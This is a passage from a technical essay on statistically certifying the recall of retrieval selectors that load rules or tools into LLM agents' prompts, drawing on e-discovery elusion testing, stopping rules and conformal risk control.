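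Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari can also use a random sample of relevant items to test how easily rewording defeats a selector. The auditor fixes a method of producing variants, such as a paraphrasing model, and counts the items for which the selector drops at least one variant. If this happens for none of 300 relevant items, the rate among all relevant items is at most 1.2%, with a 2.5% chance of error. The limit covers only the kinds of variant that the auditor chose to generate, and customers may phrase requests in other ways.

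### What the guarantee assumes

The operator has to freeze the selector before anyone looks at the audit labels. If the operator repairs the selector in response to a miss, they can use the old sample to guide the repair but not to certify the result.

The auditor also has to choose the audit rule in advance. Suppose an auditor plans for 299 labels, finds one miss, and decides to continue to 473, where one miss is acceptable. Each sample size is valid on its own, but when the true share is exactly 1%, this auditor passes the selector 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it had two chances to pass. An auditor may stop early or extend the sample only if the rule accounted for this from the start.

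The most doubtful assumption is that the labels contain no errors. A labeller who overlooks relevant items may find none in the sample even when the excluded pool contains many. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend the limit on missed items to labellers with a known minimum sensitivity s, who recognise each relevant item with probability at least s. If a share η of the excluded pool is relevant, labellers will mark at least s × η of it as relevant. Dividing an upper limit on the marked share by s therefore gives an upper limit on η.

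In the example with a clean sample of 300, the binomial limit on misses is 0.86% of the collection. If the labellers have a sensitivity of at least 90%, the limit rises to 0.95%. Redgrave's reviewers accepted 66% of the documents that the expert accepted, and at that sensitivity the limit would be 1.3%. To certify that misses are below 1% of the collection, the labellers would need a sensitivity of at least 86%.

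False alarms can only raise this limit, so they never make it invalid, but they can easily make it too high to be useful. A labeller who wrongly marks 0.5% of irrelevant items would mark at least one item in about 78% of samples of 300 irrelevant items. The operator can have someone recheck the marked items, but if the checker wrongly rejects some of them, the whole process becomes less sensitive.

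False alarms in the retrieved sample can make recall look higher than it is, because they inflate the number of relevant items the selector appears to have found. The auditor therefore also needs a maximum false-alarm rate, f. If the lower limit on the marked share of the retrieved pool is L, the truly relevant share is at least (L − f) / (1 − f). If labellers recognise at least 90% of relevant sentences and wrongly accept at most 5% of irrelevant ones, the guarantee in the example falls from 85% to about 79%.

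These corrections work only if s and f are true limits. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns that when labellers know or can guess how someone coded a document earlier, nobody can put a limit on their errors. Blind labelling removes that problem, but the minimum sensitivity still has to hold for the pairs the selector missed. Sensitivity is easiest to measure on applicable pairs that the selector retrieved, and those may be easier to label correctly. Both the selector and the labeller can miss a rule whose wording is far from the situation, and a labeller who misunderstands a rule may overlook every pair that contains it.

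## Sampling when very few rules apply to each situation

In the hypothetical operator's log, only one pair in 375 is applicable, and one excluded pair in 3,700 is a miss. A sample that would be more than large enough for most audits will therefore often contain no misses.

### Why a standard elusion sample fails

If the operator labels 2,400 random excluded pairs, the number many lawyers use by habit, the sample will contain 0.65 misses on average. The table shows the likely outcomes, taking the 1,800 found pairs as known.

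| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated recall | Recall certified at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 100% | 66% |
| 1 | 34% | 85% | 55% |
| 2 | 11% | 74% | 48% |

True recall is 90%, but none of these outcomes gives that estimate. The most common result suggests perfect recall, yet it is compatible with about 923 misses, more than four times the actual number. To have a slightly better than even chance of certifying just 85% recall, the operator would have to label about 48,000 excluded pairs.

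Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general reason. If N pairs are drawn at random, recall is R and a share a of all pairs is applicable, the variance of the recall estimate is approximately

R × (1 − R) / (N × a)

If an operator labels N random pairs of situations and rules, and the rule applies in a fraction a of pairs, only about N × a of the labels fall on applicable pairs. The operator would therefore need about 52,000 random pairs to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points. About 425 pairs would be enough to estimate accuracy to within one percentage point, but accuracy is nearly useless when so few rules apply to each situation.

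Other designs answer different questions at very different costs:

| What the operator labels | Best possible result | What that result establishes | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule in 59 random situations | Retrieval is complete in all 59 | Complete-retrieval rate of at least 95% | 88,500 |
| Random pairs until 59 are applicable | The selector retrieved all 59 | Recall of at least 95% | About 22,000 |
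| One critical rule in all 500 situations | The selector never missed it | That rule's recall in the log, exactly | 500 |

The first two results hold with 95% confidence.

### Sampling whole situations

To measure the complete-retrieval rate, an operator has to sample whole situations, because judging a single pair doesn't reveal whether the selector missed some other rule. If retrieval is complete in all 59 sampled situations, the zero-miss calculation gives a lower bound of 95% on the rate. For a claim about only the 500 logged situations, a sample of 54 would be enough. At ten seconds per judgement, one person would need about 246 hours to judge the 59 situations.

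The hypothetical operator would almost certainly fail this test. If misses are independent, only 66% of its situations would be complete (0.9⁴), or about 39 of the 59, which is enough to certify a rate of only about 55%. Even a selector with a true rate of 99% would pass only 55% of the time, and a 99% rate requires a recall of about 99.7% if misses are independent.

Tool retrieval, in which an agent must find every software tool a task needs, shows a similar gap between recall and completeness. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, compared several retrievers on 103 tasks drawing on 257 tools. When returning 16 tools, the best retriever had an average recall of 88.7% but found the complete set for only 58.3% of tasks. Most tasks needed at least six tools. If the retriever had missed tools independently at the same average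 recall, it would have found the complete set for about 49% of six-tool tasks, so the misses were probably somewhat concentrated in particular tasks.

Missing tools greatly reduced the agent's success rate. On 60 tasks from a second collection, Zhang gave an agent the 16 tools that the same retriever ranked highest. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which those 16 included every tool needed, and on 2 of the other 39. When given exactly the right tools, it succeeded on 26 of those 39. Missing rules may do less damage than missing tools, because an agent can sometimes act correctly without having read the rule.

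An overall completeness figure can hide failures on the hardest cases. On ToolRet, a public benchmark in which 55% of queries need only one tool, a standard embedding model retrieved every needed tool for 51% of queries. It did so for 67% of single-tool queries but only 13% of those needing four or more. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, report 55.2% recall and 45.2% completeness for their commercial system on the same benchmark. The gap between recall and completeness would probably be wider without so many single-tool queries, for which the two measures are identical. An operator should therefore report the complete-retrieval rate separately for situations with one applicable rule, two, and so on.

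### Why pairs from one situation are not independent

A sample of 59 situations contains about 236 applicable pairs. If the selector retrieved them all, an auditor who treated the pairs as independent would certify a recall of at least 98.7%. But one misinterpretation of a customer's message can make the selector miss every rule that applies. If the selector always retrieves either all of a situation's applicable rules or none of them, the sample contains only 59 independent tests, and the auditor can certify only 95%.

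Statisticians call this clustering and measure its cost with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. If every situation has m applicable rules, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between misses in the same situation. With four applicable rules, the design effect is 1 when misses are independent and 4 when the selector finds either all four rules or none. At 90% recall, the standard error from 59 situations is about 2 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second.

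Situations can also cluster. For example, an agent's log may contain ten steps from one conversation, or questions from a hundred customers about the same outage. Partee and colleagues ran 327 sessions with the coding agent Codex, but these were repeated attempts at 30 workflows. Their system's first recommendation contained every required tool in 93% of sessions. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the sessions were independent, but about 9 if each workflow either always succeeded or always failed.

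For their cost comparisons, Partee and colleagues handled the repetition by resampling whole workflows. They repeatedly drew workflows at random from their sample, each with all its sessions, and measured how much the result varied. An operator can do the same with situations or conversations. But like the normal approximation, resampling gives a zero-width interval when the sample contains no misses.

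The auditor can keep an exact bound by drawing one item at random from each cluster. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do this when they test reworded items, choosing one variant of each. With 300 items and no exclusions, the limit on the average share of variants excluded is again 1.2%, while a standard bound that uses every variant has a margin of 7.8 percentage points. Drawing one applicable rule per situation works the same way, but it gives every situation equal weight, so the result differs from ordinary recall if some situations have many more applicable rules than others.

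A bound based on pairs drawn individually at random from a fixed log is valid for that log even if the situations are clustered by conversation. Clustering becomes a problem when the operator applies the bound to next month's traffic, because 500 situations from 50 conversations may represent future conversations poorly.

### Collecting applicable pairs

A random sample of applicable pairs bounds recall directly, but when only one pair in 375 is applicable, the operator would have to label about 22,000 random pairs to find 59 applicable ones. Certifying 95% recall from the excluded pool takes about 23,400 labels without finding a miss, plus the labels on the retrieved pairs.

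A selector with 90% recall would retrieve all 59 applicable pairs only about once in 500 audits, so this operator needs a less ambitious plan. With 44 applicable pairs, the operator can allow up to four misses and still certify 80% recall. The selector would pass this audit about 55% of the time, and finding the 44 pairs would take about 16,500 labels.

The operator can decide in advance to stop after finding 44 applicable pairs, but can't use the selector's success on the last few as a reason to stop early. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari exclude audits in which the decision to stop, or to keep a relevant item, depends on whether the system caught the relevant items. Applicable pairs taken from customer complaints over-represent misses that caused visible trouble. A model judge can find applicable pairs much faster than people can, but the sample will leave out the ones it overlooks.

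### Sampling near misses more heavily

Most selectors rank the rules, and an applicable rule that just missed the cutoff is likelier than one ranked near the bottom. The operator can therefore label more of the near misses, provided that every excluded pair has a known, non-zero chance p of entering the sample. The estimate is then

estimated misses = the sum of 1/p over the applicable pairs in the excluded sample

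This estimator, called Horvitz–Thompson, weights each labelled pair by 1/p, as the correction for model judges does. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) uses it to estimate the precision and recall of search systems. AutoStop, a method covered in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023), uses it to estimate how many relevant documents a collection contains.

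Suppose, as in the earlier example with a reranker, that 150 of the operator's 200 misses are among 40,000 near-miss pairs and the other 50 are among 700,000 remote pairs. The operator has 2,400 labels to divide between the two groups. The typical error is the standard error of the estimated number of misses.

| Near-miss labels | Remote labels | Weight of a near miss | Weight of a remote miss | Typical error |
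|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (plain random sample) | 2,270 | 308 | 308 | 248 |
| 700 | 1,700 | 57 | 412 | 170 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 33 | 583 | 184 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 20 | 1,750 | 301 |

Sampling near misses somewhat more heavily helps, but sampling them too heavily makes the estimate worse than plain random sampling does. With only 400 labels on remote pairs, the sample contains no remote miss about 97% of the time, and the recall estimate is usually near 92%. When the sample does contain one, that pair counts as 1,750 pairs, and estimated recall falls to about 49%.

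Under Marchant and Rubinstein's formula, the most precise estimate of recall comes from sampling excluded pairs in proportion to the square root of their chance of being applicable. A near-miss pair here is about 52 times as likely to be applicable as a remote one, so the operator should sample it at only about seven times the rate. This gives the division of 700 and 1,700.

In practice the operator doesn't know these chances beforehand. Marchant and Rubinstein start from the system's own scores and update the sampling rates as labels arrive. They tested this on seven datasets whose labels they already knew. One contained about 54,000 pairs of product records, with more than a thousand non-matching pairs for every match. On that dataset, plain random sampling estimated F1, which combines precision and recall, with at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured informative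 pairs. Their confidence intervals rely on large samples.

Marchant and Rubinstein's method also guards against huge weights. It gives every relevant possibility some chance of being sampled, and the operator can mix in a fixed share of uniform draws. If half of the draws from the excluded pool are uniform, no pair's weight can exceed about 617 here, which is twice its weight in a plain random sample. They suggest the mixture for samples that someone may later reuse to estimate a different measure, but it suits this problem too.

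How much near-miss sampling helps depends on the selector. When Zhang's best retriever, which was trained on tasks from the same collection, returned 16 of 456 tools, 58% of the tools it missed ranked between 17th and 50th. Simple keyword and embedding searches more often missed the main tool the request called for. If an operator's selector makes that kind of mistake, sampling just below the cutoff may find few of the rules it missed.

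A sampling method that gives a better estimate can also certify a lower recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow an auditor to bound the misses in each group separately and add the limits together. Suppose the 700 near-miss labels include three misses and the 1,700 remote labels include none. With the error rate split equally between the groups, the upper limits are about 500 misses in the near-miss group and 1,500 in the remote group, so the operator can certify only 47% recall. The plain random sample certifies 66% about half the time.

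### Auditing critical rules separately

Overall recall gives almost no information about how reliably a selector finds a particular rule. In this log the average rule applies in only 1.3 situations, so a selector could miss the rule on accounts with a recent fraud alert every time without noticeably lowering its overall recall.

The operator can check a critical rule against all 500 situations with 500 judgements. If the labels are right, this gives the rule's exact recall in the log. Twenty critical rules would take 10,000 judgements, less than half the number needed to certify 95% overall recall.

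Future recall is harder to establish. If the fraud rule applied four times and the selector retrieved it each time, the operator can certify only that recall on future traffic is at least 47%. Certifying at least 95% would take 59 applicable situations with no misses. If the rule applies in four of every 500 situations, the operator would have to search about 7,400 to find that many. Certifying 95% recall for ten critical rules at once would take 104 applicable situations for each rule, because with ten separate bounds, at least one is more likely to be wrong.

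Company records can make the search much easier. If the bank's database marks accounts with fraud alerts, a program can find every relevant conversation from the past year without anyone reading the others. This works only when the records are enough to determine whether the rule applies. For a rule about customers who seem distressed, someone still has to read the conversations.

### Targeted searches and the 28 missing emails

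An operator can also look for misses directly, for example by searching the log for "lost wallet" and checking whether the selector retrieved the rule about cancelling cards. These searches can find misses that a random sample small enough to review would probably leave out.

A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL over portable fans worn around the neck shows that a targeted search can find relevant documents that sampling misses. The 2023 ruling by Philip Favro, the court's special master, is available on FindLaw as *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. After Deal Genius searched its email, 590,706 documents were left over. It sampled 2,397 of them and found two responsive documents. O2COOL then proposed a query combining "neck", "fan" and either of two people's names. The query returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the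 sample.

O2COOL asked for one more query, without the word "neck". It returned 18 new documents, or 50 with their attachments and related emails. Deal Genius refused to review them, partly because O2COOL had missed a deadline for objecting to the elusion test. Favro ordered the review because reading 50 documents would be little burden and the first query had shown that relevant emails remained.

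Favro also thought that the elusion test was in doubt because its sample included none of the 28 documents. But a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. The two results are also consistent. The sample contained two responsive documents, which implies about 490 in the whole null set (95% interval roughly 60 to 1,800), so the query had found only a small part of the estimated total.

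The order's stronger criticism is that the 0.08% elusion rate is potentially misleading. Deal Genius had just produced 54 documents from its revised searches. If it had found only those, 490 missed documents would put recall at about 10%.

Favro also noted that the null set contained a large amount of email from outside the period in dispute, because Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes. Irrelevant material lowers elusion without improving the search. If the hypothetical operator left 1,500 retired rules in its store, and the selector never retrieved them, the excluded pool would roughly double and elusion would fall by about half. The same 200 misses would remain, and a random sample of the same size would be about half as likely to include each one. Operators should therefore remove retired rules before drawing the sample.

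A targeted probe can prove that misses exist, but its success rate can't estimate recall because someone chose where to look. A probe that finds nothing may only have been badly worded. The operator can combine probes with random sampling by labelling everything the probes return and drawing a random sample from the rest of the excluded pool. Each miss found by a probe then counts once, and only misses in the random sample are used to represent unlabelled pairs.

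### Written test situations

When a critical rule rarely comes up, an operator can write situations in which it applies, or have a model write them, instead of searching thousands of real conversations for 59 applicable cases. If the selector misses the rule in a realistic test situation, the operator has found a weakness in it.

Passing is weaker evidence. If a model writes 59 random situations for the fraud rule and the selector retrieves the rule in all of them, the operator can certify a recall of 95%, but only on situations that this model would write from the same instructions. Real customers may describe the problem differently. A model that writes from the rule's text is also likely to reuse its vocabulary, which makes the test easier for a selector that relies on similar wording. Starting from real situations and paraphrasing them reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

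Written tests also tend to have incomplete labels. Someone writing a fraud scenario may not notice that a rule about joint accounts applies as well. The tests can then measure how often the selector finds the fraud rule, but not how often it finds every applicable rule. Zhang had a similar problem with one of the tool collections, which had no labelled tool sets. Zhang took the required tools from each task's detailed description, and cautions that other sets might also work.

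The test should run the same process as the deployed system. In many agents, the model writes its own search request, and a test that gives the selector a well-written request skips that step. Partee and colleagues ran Codex sessions in which the first search missed 24 required tools. Only one miss was a ranking error, and they attribute most of the failures to how the agent divided the task into searches.

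Results can vary widely between tests. The same system found every required tool in 93% of these sessions but for only 45% of queries on ToolRet. The sessions used a catalogue of 100 tools and ToolRet had more than 44,000, so the tests differed in difficulty. An operator who quotes a figure from written tests should say what the tests contained and report it separately from recall on real traffic.

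### Weighting rules by harm

Ordinary recall counts a missed rule about greeting customers the same as a missed rule about freezing stolen cards. To reflect the difference, the operator can give each rule a harm weight h and calculate

weighted recall = the sum of h over retrieved applicable pairs / the sum of h over all applicable pairs

Suppose 100 of the operator's 2,000 applicable pairs involve critical rules with a weight of 50, and the others have a weight of 1. With 200 misses, ordinary recall is 90%. Weighted recall is about 96% if the misses include two critical pairs, and about 69% if they include 40.

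Harm weights make random sampling less reliable because the harm weight of each critical miss in the sample is multiplied by its sampling weight. In a sample of 2,400 excluded pairs, one critical miss would add the equivalent of more than 15,000 ordinary misses. The operator can avoid this by checking the critical rules in every logged situation and sampling only the other rules, so that critical misses carry their harm weight but no sampling weight.

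Courts consider the importance of missed documents as well as their number. eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022) describes two such judgements in one case. The special master declined to require additional search terms, partly because the documents that the existing terms had missed were probably not of high value. But three defendants had to continue their document review because the last two batches still contained sufficiently important material. The Future Society/IEEE protocol recommends checking whether missed documents are important and add anything new.

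No weight for a missed rule is objectively correct, and an operator who chooses the weights after seeing the misses can make almost any selector look good. The people responsible for the consequences, such as the bank's fraud team, should set the weights before the audit. The operator should also publish unweighted recall and the number of critical misses, so readers who disagree with the weights can still judge the result.

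## Tuning the selector without invalidating the audit

An operator who has labelled a sample will want to use it to improve the selector, for example by raising k until measured recall reaches 90%. The sample then tends to overstate the new setting's recall, since the operator chose that setting partly because it happened to score well on the sample. Statisticians use the term sequential bias for the error that results from repeatedly checking an estimate and stopping at the first good result.

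### How stopping at the target misses it

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) studies reviews in which a model keeps learning from the reviewers' decisions and choosing what they read next. Before the review, someone labels a random sample of documents as relevant or not. The share of the relevant documents in the sample that the reviewers have reached gives a running estimate of recall. Many reviews stop the first time this estimate reaches the target.

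In the paper's example, every document is relevant and the target is 50%. With ten sampled documents, the review stops when the fifth turns up. Ten documents drawn at random divide the review order into eleven gaps of equal average length, so the fifth lies on average 5/11 of the way through, and expected recall is about 45%. With n sampled documents in a collection of N,

expected recall = 1/2 × n / (n + 1) × (N + 1) / N

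This is below 50% unless the sample is the whole collection, though 100 sampled documents bring it to 49.5%.

Average recall understates the risk in a single review. With ten sampled documents in a large collection, recall is below 50% about 62% of the time. With a target of 80%, the review stops at the eighth sampled document, expected recall is 73%, and 68% of reviews miss the target.

Repeated elusion tests have the same flaw. Reviewers search until little turns up and then sample the unread documents. If the sample contains too many relevant ones, they add it to the training data, resume the search and test again later. Each test is another chance to draw a sample that happens to contain few relevant documents. An operator who repairs and re-audits a selector until it passes also gives it repeated chances to pass by luck. If five successive versions are all inadequate and each has a 5%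 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 23%, even with a fresh sample every time.

### Two stopping rules

Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by deciding in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the reviewers must reach. Both of their rules estimate the t-quantile of the relevant documents, which is the point in the review order where recall reaches the target t.

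The quantile point estimate threshold rule works as follows:

1. Choose t and draw a random sample that contains r relevant documents.
2. Calculate h = (r − 1) × t + 1, and round up if it isn't a whole number.
3. Stop when the reviewers reach that many of the sampled relevant documents, and report t as the estimate of recall.

With 10 relevant documents and an 80% target, h is 8.2, so the reviewers must reach the ninth. Expected recall rises to 82%, but 38% of reviews still fall short of the target. The rule also doesn't always remove the bias. With 11 relevant documents, h is exactly 9, so the rule stops at the same point as the ordinary one, and expected recall is only 9/12, or 75%. Lewis and colleagues describe t as a conservative estimate of recall, but in this case it is too high on average.

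The quantile binomial confidence bound rule gives a guarantee:

1. Choose t and a permitted error rate α, and draw a random sample that contains r relevant documents.
2. Find the smallest j for which the chance of j or more successes in r independent trials, each with success probability t, is at most α.
3. Stop when the reviewers reach the j-th sampled relevant document.

If the review stops before recall reaches t, at least j of the sampled documents must lie in the first t of the relevant documents, and step 2 makes that unlikely. For an 80% target at 95% confidence, 13 documents are too few, because all 13 would lie in the first 80% with probability 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. With 14 the probability is 4.4%. The smallest usable sample therefore has 14 relevant documents, and the reviewers must reach all of them. Larger samples let them leave some unread:

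| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the reviewers must reach | Expected recall when they stop |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Every row guarantees at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. A larger sample lets the review stop closer to 80%, but some sizes are wasteful. With a sample of 21 documents, for example, reviewers must still reach all 21, and expected recall is 95%. Requiring reviewers to reach every sampled document also makes the rule sensitive to labelling errors, since one document wrongly labelled relevant could keep them reading almost to the end.

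### When a larger sample saves work

Reading past the target takes a lot of work because the last relevant documents are usually far apart. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 161,000 news stories for nine topics that differed in difficulty and prevalence, drawing 100 samples of each size. On one topic, the longest review with 14 relevant documents in the sample took 14 times as much work as the longest with 30. On another, the worst sample with 14 relevant documents made the review continue through 759 of 805 batches.

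Larger samples reduced these extreme costs on most topics, but they lowered the median cost on only two. They are therefore more useful for avoiding a very expensive review than for saving on a typical one.

The exception was stories about Algeria, which made up only 0.24% of the collection. Each relevant document in the sample required about 410 irrelevant labels, while the review found everything within 6,400 documents. The smallest sample therefore required the least total work. The hypothetical operator's prevalence is similar, at 0.27%, so finding 14 applicable pairs takes about 5,250 random labels, and finding 158 takes about 59,000. Overshooting also does less harm for this operator, because it lengthens a prompt instead of giving people more to read.

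No later study appears to have repeated the cost comparison, and newer stopping rules don't all offer the same guarantee. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates the total number of relevant documents. Its optimistic version uses the estimate itself, and its conservative version uses the upper end of a 95% interval. Both versions check repeatedly whether the target has been reached, so the 95% doesn't automatically apply at the point where the review stops. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* states that its confidence setting is not the share of reviews that will reach the target, although in its tests that share was usually higher than the setting.

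### Choosing how many rules to retrieve

Lewis and colleagues point out that the quantile rules also work for choosing a cutoff in any ranking. The operator draws 30 random applicable pairs, records where the selector ranks each rule in its situation, and sets k to the 28th smallest of the 30 ranks. Recall is then at least 80% with 95% confidence. If the operator instead chose the smallest k that retrieved 24 of the 30 pairs, or 80% of the sample, recall could fall below 80% up to 61% of the time.

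Fixed-sequence testing gives the same answer by a different method. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a version for limits on missed items. The operator fixes a target and a list of cutoffs before seeing any audit labels, then tests the cutoffs in order, starting with the one that retrieves the largest set. Each test has a 5% error rate. The operator stops at the first failure and uses the last cutoff that passed.

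Running ten tests doesn't require a stricter error rate for each. Shrinking the retrieved set can only add misses, so once one cutoff is inadequate, all the smaller ones are too. The operator can therefore end up with an inadequate cutoff only if the first inadequate one passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The tests can share one sample. When the procedure is applied to recall with a shared sample of applicable pairs, it selects the same k as the quantile binomial rule, provided that the list includes every k.

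The operator can't change the target afterwards, and the procedure doesn't give a separate bound for each cutoff. Getting all ten bounds at once requires an error rate of 0.5% for each. To certify that at most 1% of the excluded pool is applicable, a clean sample would then need 528 labels per cutoff instead of 299.

Many improvements involve more than choosing a cutoff from a list. After reading the misses, an operator may rewrite a prompt, switch encoders or reword rules. The operator needs a separate tuning sample for this work and can reuse it as often as necessary, while the audit sample stays unopened. If the final selector fails its audit, the operator learns something even from the result alone, so auditing the next version requires fresh labels.

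The operator can keep the overall error rate at 5% through repeated repairs by planning to use half of the remaining allowance on each audit, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. For the same 1% limit, the first three audits would need clean samples of 368, 437 and 505 labels. These increases are modest, so there is little reason to reuse old labels.

### Guarantees with high probability and on average

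*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for settings that have no natural order, such as combinations of a threshold and a reranker. The operator lists the settings and chooses a loss and a limit, for example that retrieval may be incomplete in at most 5% of situations. For each setting, the operator calculates a p-value, which is small when the sample would be surprising if the true loss were above the limit. The simplest version uses the Bonferroni correction, which accepts settings whose p-value is at most a chosen error rate, such as 5%, divided by the number of settings.

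With at least 95% probability, every accepted setting meets the limit. The operator can therefore use the same data to pick the accepted setting that loads the fewest rules, without weakening the guarantee. Accepting a setting takes 104 situations with complete retrieval when ten settings are tested, compared with 59 when only one is. All ten can share the same labelled situations, but checking 1,500 rules in each of the 45 extra situations means 67,500 more judgements. If the operator can order the settings in advance from safest to riskiest, fixed-sequence testing avoids these extra judgements.

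Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. Each of n situations has a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of applicable rules that the selector missed. The operator chooses the smallest retrieved set for which

(n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next situation as a total failure. The expected loss in that situation is then at most α, averaged over all the samples the operator might have drawn.

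Nineteen situations with complete retrieval are enough to keep the rate of incomplete retrieval at or below 5% on average across samples. But an operator draws only one sample. If the selector's scores have no ties, about 38% of operators who follow this procedure will get a threshold with a true complete-retrieval rate below 95%, and about 14% will get one below 90%. A high-probability guarantee requires 59 situations, which seem worth the effort for a rule about stolen bank cards. An average guarantee is more reasonable when errors do little harm and the operator recalibrates often.

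Conformal risk control also assumes that adding rules to the retrieved set never increases the loss. This holds for missed rules but may not hold for failed tasks, since a model can do worse with more rules in its context. Without the assumption, the true loss can be close to its maximum whatever limit the operator sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any larger one. This restores the guarantee but can make the selector load far more rules than it needs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives guarantees from how stable the chosen setting is when the calibration data change slightly.

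### Results from retrieval systems

When labels are plentiful, the stronger guarantee can require returning only slightly more documents. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on search data, with a 10% limit on the loss at each of two stages. Learn then Test, the high-probability method, returned an average of 70.25 documents per query, and a version of conformal risk control returned 67.86. On a second dataset the figures were 28.40 and 27.50. Learn then Test returned about 3% more documents in both cases.

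*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used conformal prediction, the method that conformal risk control generalises, to filter passages before a model answered questions. On one collection, the top 30 passages included 76% of the relevant ones, and the top 25 included 68%. Calibrated thresholds met their targets across the range tested. With embedding scores, filtering at a 95% target removed 22% of the text, and at a 90% target it removed 35%. The paper's headline claim that filtering shrinks the context by a factor of two to three is true only with scores from a language model or with looser targets.

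The targets in this experiment covered only passages the search returned, so an operator who calibrated a reranker this way would learn nothing about applicable rules the search missed. A model produced the relevance labels, and people checked a tenth of them.

Losses can also occur after the calibrated step. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, tested a keyword filter that selects which old conversation passages to show a chat assistant again. They counted a passage as beneficial if restoring it alone corrected a wrong answer. They used 37 beneficial passages to set the filter's cutoff, aiming to miss at most 10% of such passages on average, and froze the cutoff before looking at a separate audit sample.

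After regrading, the audit sample contained 12 clearly beneficial passages. The filter rejected one, and three others passed the filter but didn't fit in the prompt, so four never reached the model. If the passages are treated as independent, one rejection in 12 is compatible with a true miss rate for the filter of up to 34% at 95% confidence. The filter saved only 0.096% of input tokens, because it accepted 1,096 of 1,192 passages and the space limit had already excluded nearly all the others. An operator with a token limit should audit the rules in the final prompt.

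Knight and colleagues also tried 60 stricter policies on the same 75 questions, and warn that picking the best of them favours chance gains. Learned policies that choose k separately for each request need the same caution. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports one that included the right tool 90.3% of the time while showing seven tools on average, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. On a larger collection, however, the policy found the right tool less often than a fixed list of five, 61.9% against 64.7%. Operators would need to audit such a policy on their own requests.

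### When a certificate expires

A certificate stops describing the deployed system when the rules, the selector or the requests change. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) places a similar condition on its guarantee for embedding search. The guarantee covers only the calibrated workload, with the index, distance measure and procedures fixed. Even then, it applies to finding the nearest embeddings, which may not belong to the applicable rules.

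Adding 50 rules gives the hypothetical operator 25,000 new pairs that the old sample could not have included. With a top-20 selector, a new rule can also push an old one out of the prompt, so results for the old pairs can change too. If the selector checks each condition separately, new rules don't displace old ones, and the operator can audit just the additions. Editing a condition changes which pairs are applicable, so the old labels for that rule are no longer valid.

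A new embedding model can change every ranking, but the operator doesn't always have to start the audit again. On the same log, the new selector's misses can't exceed the old selector's misses plus the applicable pairs the new one drops. Suppose an earlier audit drew a clean sample of 2,400 excluded pairs, which bounded misses at 923 and certified 66% recall. If the new model drops 1,000 of the 10,000 retrieved pairs and 30 of those are applicable, misses are at most 953 and recall is at least 65%.

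Overall recall can fall without any change to the system if the mix of requests shifts. Suppose a new product accounts for 2% of applicable pairs in the log, and the selector's recall is 50% on those and about 91% on the rest. Overall recall is 90%. If the product grows to 30% of applicable pairs and recall within each group stays the same, overall recall falls to about 79%. Chakraborty and colleagues leave recalibration under such shifts to future work, and Lewis and colleagues leave open how to handle collections that grow during a review.

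### Renewing a certificate

After a major change, the best remedy is a fresh random sample of current traffic. Requests can also drift unnoticed, so a rolling audit labels some new situations every week and drops the oldest. Checking 20 critical rules in 100 new situations takes 2,000 judgements, or between five and six hours at ten seconds each. A longer window gives a tighter bound but reacts more slowly. If recall collapses this week, three quarters of a four-week sample will predate the collapse.

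Weekly certificates also bring back the problem of repeated chances for error. If each has a 5% error rate, an average of up to two or three a year could be false. To keep the chance of any false certificate in a year to 5%, the operator can divide the 5% allowance by 52. Certifying 95% recall from a sample with no misses then takes 136 applicable pairs each week instead of 59.

Anytime-valid methods let an operator check after every label and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. One version tests whether the selector misses at least 10% of applicable pairs. The operator starts with a score of 1 and labels randomly drawn applicable pairs one at a time. Each retrieved pair multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, and each miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.10. If the true miss rate is 10% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator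 can therefore certify 90% recall as soon as the score reaches 20.

This takes 36 pairs if the selector retrieves them all, compared with 29 for a sample of fixed size. After one miss it takes 56, compared with 46. The extra labels let auditors continue after a disappointing start. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari list confidence sequences, bounds that hold at every sample size at once, among the valid ways to continue an audit. *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and Noel, 2023) applied them to document review.

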